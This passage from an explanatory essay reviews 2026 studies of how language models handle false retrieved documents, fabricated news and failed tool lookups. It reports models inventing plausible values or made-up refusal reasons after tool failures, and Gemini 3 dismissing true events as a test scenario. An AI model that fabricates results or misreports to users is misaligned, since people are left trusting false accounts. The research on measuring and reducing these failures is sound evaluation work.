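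That experiment used 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and gave five models one sentence containing a false answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a smaller test on 100 of the questions, in which the instructions warned that the document might contain errors.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Same, well-known subjects only | Told to use its own knowledge |
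|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the instructions told the models to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer essentially every time. This instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. The form of the conversation also mattered. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time when the user reminded it of its earlier answer, but 84.0% of the time when the earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own previous turn.

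Jeripity Venkata found that models resisted the false sentence more when the question was about something well known, as measured by Wikipedia page views. This is reasonable, since a model is more likely to be right about a famous film than an obscure one. Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong. Some of the claims Llama resisted were absurd, such as one that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the US politician Rand Paul.

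How much a model relies on its memory also depends on how the question is worded. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but changing only the wording of the question could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. A developer who tests a model's resistance to false documents with one style of question will therefore learn little about its resistance under another style.

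### What it costs to check every document

Many chatbots retrieve documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those documents are wrong. In the harshest test, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions, each with a common misconception as the retrieved text, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The model answered 15.0% correctly. This rose to 62.0% when a procedure made it state the document's answer and its own, find the claim on which they conflicted, and decide between them.

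A larger test used 2,250 questions, each asked once with a sound document and once with an altered one. The procedure again helped with the altered documents but did harm with the sound ones.

| | False document | Sound document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answering | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| Explicit checking | 78.1% | 67.2% |

Checking a document gains 15.1 points when it is false and loses 17.7 when it is sound. If these rates held in practice, checking every document would help on balance only if more than about 54% of them were false. Few real collections are likely to contain that many false documents, so a system would do better to check only suspicious ones, provided it could identify them. Chen and colleagues tried this with a rule that sent 30% of the false-document questions to the full procedure, but it did only about one point better than a random 30% would have.

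Much of the gain from checking came from simply instructing the model to override the document when it conflicted with established facts, which raised accuracy on false documents to 73.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also written the false documents, which may have made it unusually likely to accept them. Three Claude models were 76–79% accurate with ordinary answering, and the checking procedure added only two to five points.

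Newer models also have trouble telling false documents from true ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, invented news articles relevant to a forecast. The articles reversed 74–82% of forecasts that had pointed the other way. Yet when asked directly whether a passage was fabricated, the models flagged the invented articles but also nearly half of the genuine news. A verdict of "fake" therefore only about doubles the odds that an article is fake, for example raising a 1% probability to about 2%. The strongest defence in the study discarded 39% of the genuine news.

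### Broken readings that models passed on

A false article can look normal, but models also relay plainly damaged readings. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,024 requests for facts such as an account balance or a sensor reading. The model had to call a tool, a program that looks up the value, and the tool always returned something unusable. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning, or if it declined to give a value and invented a reason, such as a privacy policy.

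The main results cover the 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer. With a typical business prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.1% of them. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported that it had failed.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| "Success", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "Success", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
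| "Success", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An error or a timeout | 0.0% |

These rates combine responses that invented a plausible value with responses that repeated the damaged value as if it were the answer. Both are failures, but telling a user that a balance is "#Zx!!" is less dangerous than inventing a plausible balance.

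One remedy is to mark failures where they occur. A tool that finds no usable value should return an error, because the program that reads the database can check this more reliably than a model that receives only the result. NASA's software did something similar when it flagged low ozone readings and kept them. A tool can mark only the faults it can detect, though. A simple check would catch most of the benchmark's faults, but the sensors that froze at ordinary angles before the Perpignan accident would have passed any check on the format of their readings.

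A second remedy is to give the model a way to report a failure. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line before each answer stating whether the lookup had succeeded, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the result without giving it a failure label lowered the rate only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. However, every reading in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly. Because Chen and colleagues found losses with sound documents, developers should test the instruction on working tools before relying on it.

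*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by pairing each task that an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one that it should decline or question. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models averaged about 55% when a tool failed but 28% when two sources conflicted, for example when a file gave its version as 2024 and a registry gave 2025.

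### Whether these are failures to judge evidence

One could object that none of these cases is about judging evidence, because Gemini 3 didn't have the date, ChatGPT didn't search, and the tool benchmark measures honesty.

A missing date does not fully explain Gemini 3's behaviour. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that the model's built-in instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but a summary of its reasoning still described her true account of recent events as a "purely fictional scenario". Blair thinks the model too readily assumes it is being tested. Some suspicion is justified because developers do test models on invented scenarios, but this model seems to have greatly overestimated the share of its inputs that were invented. Blair's evidence comes from a few chats with one model, so it can't show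 how common the problem is.

The objection is stronger for ChatGPT. It had not searched for news reports, so it had none to reject, and its only evidence was Barrett's question. Its mistake was to deny the event instead of saying that it could not determine whether it had happened.

In the tool benchmark, a general willingness to deceive is an unlikely explanation, because the same model was honest in all 172 cases where the tool reported a failure. Having to state whether the lookup had worked removed nearly all the other dishonest responses, which suggests that the model could usually recognise a damaged value but did not do so when it answered. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap. In 74% of the cases where agents wrongly went ahead with a task whose problem appeared only during the work, a tool's output had already shown them the warning sign.

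These experiments measure what models answer, which is weak evidence of what they treat as true. A model that adopts a false director's name when told to use only the document may just be following instructions. A model's stated reasons can mislead too. When Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that there was no conflict and that it would trust the document, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the Claude models' accuracy hardly changed. The giveaways that Gemini 3 listed for Karpathy may therefore have played no part in its rejection of his evidence. A more direct test of judgement would vary how often a source is wrong, show the model the source's record, and measure whether the model's reliance on the source changes by the right amount.
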